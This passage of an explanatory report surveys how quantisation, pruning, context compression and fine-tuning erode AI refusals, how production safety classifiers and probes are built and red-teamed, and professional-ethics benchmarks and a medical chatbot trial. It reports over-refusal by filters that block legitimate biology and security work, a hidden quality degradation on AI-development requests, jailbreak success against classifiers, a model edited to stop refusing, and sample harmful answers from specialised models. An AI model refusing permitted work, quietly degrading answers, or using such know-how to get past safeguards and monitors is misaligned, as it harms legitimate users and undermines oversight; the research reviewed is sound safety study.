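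A second judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 answers, and Kadadekar reports that none of the ten versions changed category. However, no human checked the labels, and a single researcher did the whole audit. The requests were all in English, and none involved a longer conversation. Leading commercial models are far larger than 7 billion parameters and may respond to quantisation differently.

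### Why some quantised models keep refusing

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, found that quantising four ordinary models to 4 bits did not reduce their refusals. On 313 harmful requests, the refusal rate rose from 95.8% to 96.2% for Gemma-2-9B, from 75.4% to 78.9% for Qwen3-8B, and by about 2 points for two smaller Qwen3 models. None of the four gave more harmful answers than before.

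The largest rise was only 11 requests, which could be due to chance, so the results are better evidence that quantisation preserved refusals than that it strengthened them. Prosvirnin and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues, in which moderate 4-bit quantisation preserved or improved trustworthiness in some cases.

Kadadekar's audit and this experiment have no models or quantised formats in common, so several things could explain the different results, including the rounding method. AWQ and GPTQ use a sample of text to estimate which rounding errors matter most, while the format that Prosvirnin and colleagues used does not. If the sample contains few harmful requests, AWQ and GPTQ might preserve the model's ordinary writing but weaken its refusals. Neither study tested this, and it would not explain why Qwen2.5-7B apparently passed the audit in both formats.

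The original model also matters. In the same GPTQ format, Llama-3.2-1B lost 68 points and the 3-billion-parameter version lost 21, perhaps because smaller models tolerate rounding errors less well. But size is not the only factor, since Qwen3-1.7B kept its refusals in the other format.

Another of the models was a copy of Qwen3-4B that someone had edited to stop it refusing. At 4 bits, its share of harmful answers fell slightly, from 90.4% to 87.5%, and its internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones more clearly. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding partly erased the precise edit. In an ordinary model, rounding could similarly blur the changes that safety training made.

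They also looked for damage that refusal rates might miss. Before a model starts its answer, its internal activity gives some indication of the words it is ready to use. At 4 bits, all three ordinary Qwen3 models refused harmful requests as often as before, but their internal activity when reading those requests shifted towards words associated with compliance. This could make them easier to jailbreak, but the experiment did not include jailbreaks.

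Models with the same refusal rate can also differ in how often they give harmful answers. A program that searched for typical refusal phrases found none in the answers of either the edited model or Qwen3-SafeRL-4B, which its developers had trained to offer safe alternatives. A judge model rated 90.4% of the edited model's answers harmful, compared with 34.5% of Qwen3-SafeRL-4B's, though the second figure may be too high. A buyer therefore needs to know what a model says when it does not refuse.

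### Removing weights

Pruning removes weights that a model can do without. Wanda, a popular pruning method, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical strength of the signal it receives, then removes the weights with the lowest results.

In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested three models on 12,148 questions about people, on topics such as age and religion. None of the questions gave enough information for an answer, so the models should have said they could not tell. The researchers counted how often the models chose a stereotype instead. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. These are the results after Wanda, a pruning method, removed half of the weights.

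| Model | Change in perplexity | Stereotyped answers before | Stereotyped answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +3.5% | 28.2% | 51.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +27.6% | 14.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | +46.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

Mistral's perplexity rose by far the least, but it was the only model that gave more stereotyped answers. A buyer who used perplexity to decide which pruned model had changed least would therefore have chosen the one whose bias had grown most. When Wanda removed 70% of the weights, all three models became more biased, and 47–59% of the questions that had never produced a stereotyped answer now sometimes did.

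The pruned models also took up as much storage as the originals and ran no faster on the Apple computers in the study. Wanda had replaced scattered weights with zeros, and ordinary software stores and multiplies a zero like any other number. Removing whole sections of a model can save money, but zeroing scattered weights can do so only with special hardware or software.

Stable average scores can hide this kind of damage. Rath and Maliakkal cite a study of 50 quantised models in which up to 21% of answers switched from biased to unbiased or the reverse, while overall bias scores barely changed. A bank that quantises its model could therefore treat many customers differently even if the average score stays the same.

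In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared pruning with quantisation in LLaVA, a 13-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. They gave it harmful requests and used a judge model to separate coherent refusals from harmful answers and nonsense.

| Version | Coherent refusals | Harmful answers | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
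| Original | 39.0% | 61.0% | 0% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 33.9% | 64.2% | 1.9% |
| 30% of weights removed | 31.7% | 64.4% | 3.8% |
| 50% of weights removed | 22.0% | 56.1% | 22.0% |

The last version would rank as the safest on a test that counted only harmful answers, but it gave fewer of them because more than a fifth of its output made no sense. Incompetent models can score well on AgentHarm for a similar reason. Testers therefore have to measure safety and capability on the same version. The 4-bit version used the same kind of rounding as Prosvirnin and colleagues' models, and its refusal rate was 5 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

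Elluru and colleagues also pruned the 30 components that seemed most important for refusals. This damaged refusals no more than pruning randomly chosen components did, so protecting a few important parts of this model would probably not be enough to preserve its refusals.

### Compressing the request

A model uses a lot of computing power to read a long document. Context compression reduces the computation needed by having a second model, called an encoder, turn the text into a much shorter list of numbers.

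Nguyen and Lin (2026) found, in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, that models refused fewer harmful requests when the whole request was compressed. On the HarmBench test, the refusal rate fell from 84.0% to 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 57.5% to 16.5% for one version of Mistral-7B. For a later version with a different encoder, the rate fell only from 28.5% to 23.5%. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B refused an uncompressed request for blackmail methods but offered some general strategies when the same request was compressed.

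The likely cause is that developers train an encoder to produce numbers from which a model can reconstruct the meaning of the text, but not to keep the features that trigger a refusal. Nguyen and Lin examined two of the models and found that the internal activity that normally accompanies a refusal had collapsed, even though the models still understood the requests.

They could largely repair this without retraining the models. They measured the average change in the compressed numbers when a request carried a note that it violated safety guidelines. They then added that change to new requests, using a small classifier to apply it mainly to the harmful parts. At the strongest setting, the first Mistral model's refusal rate returned to 57.5%, and the model still refused almost no harmless requests. The repair works only with encoders that always produce the same number of outputs.

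The experiment was a stress test. Developers usually compress only the documents and leave the user's question as ordinary text, so a typical system might lose fewer refusals. The results apply most directly to systems in which one program compresses everything before another answers.

### Fine-tuning for a specialised job

An organisation can make a medical or legal assistant by fine-tuning a general model on examples of the work. Earlier research found that this can weaken safety even when the examples are harmless. Prosvirnin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues among the evidence that such changes can affect safety without affecting quality.

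Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, describe a later experiment with Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo in which fine-tuning on ordinary instructions sharply reduced refusals within five training steps. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could be enough to cause this drop.

This is surprising because safety seems to depend on a small part of a model. Changing the weights is like moving in some direction. If only 100 of a billion directions affect safety, a random movement would barely change how safe the model is. Training a model to solve mathematics problems should therefore leave its refusals almost intact.

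Springer and colleagues argue that training drifts towards the sensitive directions even when it starts by avoiding them. Suppose one weight mainly affects mathematics and another mainly affects refusals. At first, training on mathematics changes only the mathematics weight. But as that weight changes, a different value of the refusal weight may become better for mathematics, so training starts to change the refusal weight too.

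In their model, the distance travelled in the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time, t. The damage to safety grows with the square of that distance. Early in training, it therefore grows at least in proportion to

λ × γ² × t⁴

where λ is how quickly safety deteriorates along the sensitive directions and γ is how strongly training bends towards them. Training for twice as long does 16 times as much damage. Safety can therefore look stable for a while and then fail quickly.

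By this argument, a defence may be weak if it identifies the sensitive directions only at the start and blocks movement along them, because those directions change during training. Developers would probably have to recalculate them every few steps, as Sun and colleagues did to protect general abilities from safety training.

Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but only when three conditions hold. Safety must depend on a few sensitive directions, training must initially avoid them, and training must then bend towards them. Their main proof also assumes that the original model meets its safety goals perfectly, although they say a weaker assumption is enough.

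Researchers tested part of the theory by fine-tuning two small models on seven datasets. Every dataset made the models more harmful. Bad medical advice and risky financial advice had about as much effect as openly harmful examples. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on unchecked records could therefore weaken its refusals as well as teach it medical errors.

The researchers then calculated how far each set of weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions. When training changed all the weights, the overlap was generally greater for the more damaging datasets, with one exception. When they used LoRA to train only a few added weights, the overlap did not clearly indicate harm. They also could not feasibly calculate how strongly training bent towards the sensitive directions, so these tests do not confirm the fourth-power law.

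If the law holds even roughly, how much to fine-tune is an important safety decision. Halving the training time would cut the predicted damage to a sixteenth of its size, and the model might still learn most of the job. To find a good stopping point, a developer would have to save several versions during training and test each for safety and skill at the job.

### What a retest costs

A buyer cannot know how much a cheaper model saves until someone has tested the exact version the buyer will use, with the same quantised format, fine-tuning and software for compressing requests. For example, safety results for the original Llama-3.2-1B would badly mislead a buyer of its GPTQ version.

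Based on Kadadekar's records, a simple retest would cost roughly $1.25 per version. Across all 51 versions, generating the answers for the safety tests took about 35 hours on a graphics processor, and the first judge model took another 15. Kadadekar used a laptop for the smaller models and rented a processor for the larger ones at $0.77 an hour. At that rate, all 50 hours would cost $38.50. The second judge cost $25, which brings the total to about $63.50.

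That is too little to justify skipping the test, although it excludes staff time and applies only to small models. A retest of this size can reveal a 68-point fall in refusals but is too small to show whether a model meets a strict limit on rare medical errors.

In the earlier hospital example, checking whether the model meets the limit on severe errors would take about 300,000 answers. At Kadadekar's rates, generating the answers and having one model judge them would cost about $330. If the hospital did not trust a judge model to recognise severe errors and instead paid nurses $3 to check each answer, the review would cost $900,000.

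Suppose quantisation cut the cost of running the hospital's expensive model from $0.50 to $0.25 a message. The hospital would need 3.6 million messages to recover the cost of the nurses' review, which would take almost ten years at 1,000 messages a day. The review would cost less if nurses checked only the answers in which the original and quantised models gave different advice. But someone would first have to test the original thoroughly, and software would have to find the differences reliably.

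A supplier serving 500 hospitals of the same size could recover the $900,000 in about a week if it kept the savings and gave every hospital the same version. If each hospital fine-tuned its own copy, each copy would need a new test.

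## Measurements of safety filters and restricted access in production

A hospital can retest a small open model on its own computer for a few dollars, but the largest commercial models run behind safety filters on their developers' machines. Only the developers see how those filters handle millions of real requests. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of their measurements.

### How a filter surrounds a model

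Most of these filters are safety classifiers. An input classifier reads the user's request. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After each word or part of a word, it estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and the software cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that Anthropic built to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team began with a "constitution" that listed topics to allow, such as school chemistry, and topics to block, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote sample requests and answers on each topic. The team translated and reworded these samples to add variety, then trained the classifiers on them. Including the allowed topics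 improved resistance to attacks by more than 40%, probably because the classifiers could then block more without stopping harmless requests.

A developer has to balance the dangerous answers a filter stops against the harmless requests it refuses and the compute it uses. Lowering the filter's threshold blocks more dangerous answers but also more harmless ones. A larger classifier distinguishes the two better but uses more compute. Sharma and colleagues put safety first in an early prototype. Some 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and none found a method that produced even half-detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a real product.

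For the improved version, the team first set limits on false alarms, including at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from a public chat dataset. They then chose the thresholds that stopped the most attacks within those limits. The low refusal rate was therefore partly a design choice, and a developer more worried about weapons could have accepted a higher one.

### Why the newer filter costs less

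*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the improved version of the classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system. Of the 339 people who got the model to answer at least one of eight forbidden questions, four got it to answer all eight, one of them using a single method for every question.

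Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* introduced a replacement for the company's older pair of classifiers in January 2026. The new system uses about 1% extra compute and has a refusal rate of 0.05%. Anthropic had first tried a classifier that reads the request and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless when read without the question. This cut successful attacks by more than half but used 50% more compute than the older pair.

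The saving came from no longer running a full classifier on every exchange (a request and its answer). As a model processes text, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that it uses to work out the next word. Anthropic trained a probe to read them. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

suspicion score = w₁ × activation 1 + w₂ × activation 2 + …

The probe uses activations that the model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. The software averages the probe's score over recent words so that one odd word does not trigger a further check. If the average is high enough, a separate classifier reads the whole exchange, and the final decision combines both scores.

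During a month of live traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. If the classifier added 20% to the cost of each exchange it read, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would add 0.055 × 20%, or 1.1%, to the cost overall. This is close to the 1% that Anthropic reports.

The system can also tolerate many false alarms from the probe, because a flagged exchange goes to the classifier without the user noticing. Out of every million exchanges, the probe flagged about 55,000, and the whole system refused about 500.

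Anthropic calculated the 1% figure for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, an expensive model. The same filter would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model. For the hospital that pays $0.50 a message for its expensive model, a 23.7% surcharge would add about 12 cents a message, and a 1% surcharge would add half a cent.

### Refusals per million

A rise of 0.38 percentage points is 3,800 extra refusals per million, and a rate of 0.05% is 500 per million. Anthropic describes the change as an 87% drop, but the two figures do not measure quite the same thing:

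- The 2025 figure counts conversations, while the 2026 figure counts single requests. If a conversation contains five requests, 500 refusals per million requests could affect up to 2,500 conversations per million.
- The 2025 figure is for a filter that covered only chemical weapons. A version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as the 2026 filter does, refused about 1.74%, or 17,400 per million.
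- The 2025 figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic found that the increase was not statistically significant.

The different units make the improvement look larger than it was, although the narrower coverage in 2025 partly offsets this. Anthropic also measured four designs on live traffic, which allows a fairer comparison. A serious weakness here means an attack that got fairly detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

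| Design | Compute (older pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of input and output classifiers | 100 | 19 | 730 |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 9 | 380 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if suspicious | 28 | 9 | 360 |
| Probe first, classifier if suspicious | 3.5 | 5 | 500 |

By this comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 730 to 500 per million. The fall in compute is much larger and easier to believe. Replacing the small classifier with a probe cut compute to an eighth. It also seems to have raised refusals from 360 to 500 per million, although Anthropic measured the designs at different times and the traffic may have changed. The safety gain is the least certain because testers found only one serious weakness in the final design in 198,000 attempts, so the true rate could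 be five times higher.

Some of the refusals may also be correct, because live traffic includes a few people who really do want help with a weapon.

### Who gets refused

Most people never ask about anything close to a chemical weapon, so an average over all users contains little information about chemists. Sharma and colleagues tested the 2025 chemical weapons filter on several kinds of material.

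| Material | Share stopped |
|---|---|
| All conversations on Claude.ai | 0.38% (extra refusals) |
| General chemistry exam questions (MMLU) | 1.5% |
| Ordinary users' chemistry questions | 3.4% (extra refusals) |
| Graduate-level chemistry questions (GPQA) | 26.05% |

The filter stopped graduate-level questions nearly 70 times as often as it stopped ordinary conversations. If 1% of users were specialists with a refusal rate of 26%, and everyone else had a rate of 0.12%, the average refusal rate would still be 0.38%.

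Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions while catching the same share of attacks, so a developer could help chemists by spending more on compute. Moving to cheaper filters may make things worse for them, since Anthropic found that its probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. The 2026 system's figure of 500 refusals per million is an average over all users.

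### Handing the request to a weaker model

A filter does not have to end in a refusal. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one of these filters fires, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The average quality that a user gets is then

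(1 − p) × quality of the stronger model + p × quality of the weaker model

where p is the share of requests that trigger a filter. Suppose the stronger model scores 80 on some job and the weaker one scores 70. With p at 5%, the user gets an average of 79.5. If the filter simply refused and a refusal were worth nothing, the average would be 76. A biologist whose every request triggered the filter would get 70 with the fallback and 0 without it.

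In Anthropic's early data, fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers found higher rates on difficult material. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These outside figures are valuable because most of the others come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the models they measured.

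Fewer than 5% of sessions could still mean almost 50,000 sessions per million, about a hundred times the weapons filter's 500 refusals per million. The gap in harm is smaller, because a session can contain many requests and a fallback harms the user less than a refusal. But breadth clearly matters, since the 2026 weapons filter blocks a narrow set of dangerous information, while Fable's filters initially blocked most of biology.

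Anthropic deliberately released Fable 5 with a broad biology filter, which could send even questions about symptoms or laboratory results to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company was worried about biological weapons, and that perfecting the filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. An August update cut these fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests and let Fable help more with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

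Security staff face similar limits. Anthropic blocks clearly criminal work, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks penetration testing, in which an organisation hires people to try to break into its own systems, though it recognises that this is part of security professionals' daily work. To leave a safety margin, it blocks "a large fraction" of less risky requests too, such as scanning public systems. It intends to allow debugging, patching and analysing security logs, but the safety margin can lead it to block some of these requests as well.

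A filter may fire even when the user has typed nothing suspicious. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, describes a complaint from Mike Famulare, a disease modeler at the Gates Foundation, who reported that a filter fired when he typed "hello" in six sessions in a row. He concluded that it was reacting to the instructions and tool descriptions that his software sent with each message. This is one user's report, but Anthropic warns on a help page that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. A harmless question about a long medical record could therefore trigger a fallback because of something elsewhere in the record.

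Fable also had a limit, hidden from users, that made its help less effective on some requests about developing advanced language models. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised a visible fallback instead, as the software developer Simon Willison recorded. In high-stakes work, a hidden loss of quality can be worse than a refusal, because the user has no reason to seek help elsewhere.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to Fable and similar models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. It does not use the data for training. A hospital or law firm with strict confidentiality duties may still be unable to accept the retention, and a filter's trigger rate does not count customers who cannot use the model for this reason.

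### Opening the strongest abilities to vetted users

Developers can lift some filters for people whose work they have checked. Claude Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but lacks its cybersecurity filters. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and has since introduced a verification programme for life scientists.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company believes that Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features at first. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that other users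 can ask it to check code for security problems but not to write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. OpenAI plans to widen access through Daybreak, a programme for defenders.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. These tests do not measure how often Astra refuses legitimate security work.

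OpenAI expects the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. They may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that seem unrelated to security. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in other companies' software built on Astra, the task stops. An agent updating a hospital's records overnight could stop halfway through, so the hospital would need a way to notice and finish the work.

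The monitor checks for unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for monitoring every task in which Astra uses tools, but gives no figure to compare with Anthropic's 1%.

Complaints about restricted access are easier to find than measurements of it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted defenders. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that Astra's staggered release later frustrated users, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised broader access soon.

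Under the rules of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, vetted users still face some safeguards and refusals. Approved organisations can use the models only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and cannot build that access into products for outside customers. A security company could therefore use a model on a client hospital's network with permission, but could not sell the hospital a product that contains it. A small hospital without security staff would have fewer ways to benefit, although attackers may target it too.

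### Partial answers instead of refusals

All these systems have to classify requests as acceptable or unacceptable, but many requests could be harmless or dangerous depending on who is asking. OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person could be preparing a holiday show or making explosives. A model that can only comply or refuse risks either helping a bomb-maker or turning away someone with an ordinary question.

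OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, lets the model explain general principles while leaving out details that would make the answer dangerous. The model learns this behaviour during training, so the method does not require a second program to check each answer.

The earlier comparison between GPT-5 Thinking and o3 included requests of this kind. OpenAI reports that the improvement in safety was especially clear on them, and that the remaining unsafe answers were less severe. Severity matters because a vague hint and complete instructions count as equal failures in a filter's success rate. OpenAI also claims that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer needless refusals. If so, Sol was not on the Pareto frontier, and some of its refusals did not improve safety.

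A partial answer can omit information someone needs, as Claude Opus's replies to the alprazolam patient did. A company that counted only outright refusals would miss these omissions.

### What a refusal buys

The filters mainly look for help with deliberate harm, especially weapons and cyberattacks. A wrong dose for a patient who asked in good faith would probably pass through all of them. Anthropic's probe can let 94.5% of exchanges through without further checks because few ordinary requests resemble a request for a weapon. Wrong doses would be harder to catch because they can look just like correct ones. In the earlier hospital example, the screening program had to send one message in five to a nurse to flag 96% of severe errors. The cost of a filter for medical mistakes therefore can't be reliably estimated from the low cost of a weapons filter.

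Even for weapons, developers can count the attacks that a filter stops in tests but not the disasters it prevents. For a rough estimate of how much a filter must prevent to be worthwhile, suppose each mistaken refusal costs the user $5 and a successful weapons attack would do $10 billion of damage. At 500 mistaken refusals per million exchanges, a billion exchanges would cost users $2.5 million. Leaving out the cost of compute, the filter would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an attack during those exchanges by more than 1 in 4,000. The early prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, would cost users $2.2 billion and would have to reduce the chance by more than 22 percentage points.

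## Tests and trials in medicine, law and finance

A financial adviser might ask a model how to show clients only a fund's profitable years. Such selective reporting would mislead the clients and break the profession's rules, but a weapons filter would not flag the request. Benchmarks can test whether a model refuses to help with such misconduct, but researchers have to run trials with people to learn whether patients and clients end up better off.

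### Requests that break professional rules

In *TRIDENT*, Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from three codes of conduct: the American Medical Association's principles for doctors, the American Bar Association's rules for lawyers and the CFA Institute's standards for investment professionals. They used jailbroken models to write 1,000 requests in each field, each inviting someone to break a particular rule. Three annotators checked every request, and the team kept only those that all three agreed broke a rule, which left 911 in finance, 887 in law and 837 in medicine.

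The team gave the requests to 19 models. Two other models scored each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (doing everything the user asked). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both general models, refused most reliably. Some open general models refused at first but then listed tactics that the user could misuse.

Several specialised models did worst. When a user asked how to leak client information to the press without getting caught, GPT-4o refused, while a legal model called DISC-LawLLM suggested encrypted messaging apps and anonymous email. Results also varied within a field. Of two financial models given the adviser's question about profitable years, FinGPT refused and FS-LLaMA suggested highlighting strong quarters.

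These results do not show that specialisation made the models less safe. At least four of the nine specialised models have only 7 billion parameters, and the team did not test the general models they were built from. Specialisation is still a plausible cause, since fine-tuning also made models more harmful in Springer and colleagues' tests.

A model could get a perfect score on TRIDENT by refusing everything. To check for this, Hui and colleagues also gave the models 2,000 harmless questions in each field, and no model refused more than 1.1% of them. But the questions came from existing tests of case law, financial reports and medical knowledge. Few would look harmful, so they are a weak test of over-refusal.

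Some of the benchmark's requests deserve an answer. In one, a doctor wants to know whether they can withhold a negative test result from a patient. The team counted Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer, that US law and ethical guidelines generally forbid this, as safe. A refusal with no explanation would also have scored well, but the doctor would not have learned the rule. Another request is for a memo telling lawyers to be "extra aggressive" in cross-examination, which some trial lawyers might consider part of the job. The annotators had taken relevant university courses and passed an ethics quiz, but they did not need a licence to practise. Experienced professionals might have judged such borderline cases differently.

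The scores also measure whether a model refuses, not whether its other answers are accurate. They would not show that a legal assistant invents court cases, an error judges have punished lawyers for.

### Training on the rules themselves

Annotation for TRIDENT cost more than $18,000, or about $7 for each request that the team kept. A developer who needed new examples every time a rule changed would face that kind of expense repeatedly. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, tried to avoid it by training models directly on written policies. Their method has three steps:

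1. A strong model reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it.
2. The model in training answers each request without seeing the policy, and a copy that can see the policy answers it too. The software keeps the requests for which the policy makes the most difference.
3. The model answers those requests again without the policy. At each word, the copy calculates how likely it would be to choose each possible next word, and the software adjusts the model's weights to bring its own probabilities closer to the copy's.

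After training, the model should behave as though it could see the policy. The second step uses a simple score:

policy sensitivity = average log-probability of the model's own answer − average log-probability of the policy-guided answer

Both averages are per word and use the probabilities of the model that cannot see the policy. If this model gives every word of its own answer a probability of 0.8 and every word of the guided answer 0.2, the score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.2, or about 1.39, so the request is useful for training. If both probabilities were 0.8, the score would be zero, meaning the model already behaves much as the policy requires. Choosing requests by this score instead of at random raised the share of attacks the model resisted on one jailbreak test from 74% to 88%.

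The model learns from its own answers, which may help preserve its other abilities, as it seemed to in Lee and colleagues' experiments. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on a general safety policy.

| Version | Harmful requests and jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered in full | Average on knowledge and reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
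| Original | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8% |
| Policy added to the prompt, no training | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0% |
| Null-space method | 8.2% | 84.8% | 43.6% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6% |

PolicyAlign was safer, more capable and less prone to over-refusal than the other trained versions, but it doubled the share of harmless requests that the model failed to answer in full, from 5.6% to 11.2%.

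Niu and colleagues' null-space method again caused almost no loss on the capability tests, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered in full was nearly 10 percentage points lower.

Wu, Fang and colleagues then trained the same model on the professional codes that TRIDENT uses. The difference between methods was largest in finance. The original model answered 99.94% of harmless financial requests in full, compared with 99.32% after PolicyAlign and 85.63% after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning also reduced accuracy on questions about company finances from 42% to 35%, while PolicyAlign left it at 42%.

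In law, the average harmfulness score on the GuardSet-X benchmark fell from 3.94 to 2.08, and the model answered 98.5% of harmless requests. In medicine, accuracy on exam questions fell from 58.9% to 57.3%, compared with 45.95% after ordinary fine-tuning. The 45.95% figure may be a copying error, because it has the same four digits as the fine-tuned model's score on a general knowledge test.

These average harmfulness scores are compatible with serious failures. In finance, the average on GuardSet-X fell from 4.29 to 2.21 on the five-point scale, but a model that clearly refused 70% of harmful requests and fully complied with the other 30% would average 2.2. The improvement on TRIDENT's financial requests, from 1.93 to 1.13, is also less impressive than it looks, because the training and test requests were based on the same code and a model wrote both.

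Training a model of this size takes only about 10 hours of processor time. Preparing the policy may take more effort. The team rewrote each code as short, clear instructions before training, and a hospital's own policies may be long or contradict one another. All the tests used single messages, so they could not show whether a user could get the model to break the policy by persisting over a longer conversation.

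### Members of the public with a chatbot

People may misunderstand or ignore good advice, or leave out information a model needs. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. The researchers preregistered the trial, publishing their plan in advance.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined themselves as the patient. They chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios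 directly to the models, a comparison they added after registering their plan.

| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients (another model) using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of chatbot users of naming a relevant condition. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The two groups were about equally likely to choose the right course of action. Both tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was, which is more dangerous in an emergency than overestimating it.

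Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important details, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models still named a relevant condition in 66–73% of all conversations, about twice as often as participants did in their final answers.

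Participants also struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were relevant, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Offering several possibilities left the decision to the person least able to make it, though the approach may seem cautious.

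The models were also inconsistent. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. A model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

A developer could make a chatbot look safer by having it send almost everyone to hospital. It would rarely miss an emergency, but people with minor complaints would waste time and fill emergency departments. Bean and colleagues found no significant evidence that the chatbots made people overestimate urgency. Having the chatbot ask the questions a doctor would ask and then recommend one clear next step might be a better way to improve safety. It could also make the chatbot more helpful, but the trial did not test such a design.

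Two cheaper tests, examination questions and simulated patients, would not have predicted these results. The models usually passed medical examination questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on those questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the corresponding scenario right. The simulated patients were too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. Their performance on a scenario was only weakly related to that of real people.

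The people who used the models in the trial were not real patients, so they were not in pain or frightened and could describe only the symptoms in the script. Someone with a real headache could notice and report more, or could panic. The models were also old by the time *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* appeared in February 2026, because the team had collected its data between August and October 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but lack of knowledge was not the main problem, because the old models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they were given all the facts.

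### A second check for clinicians

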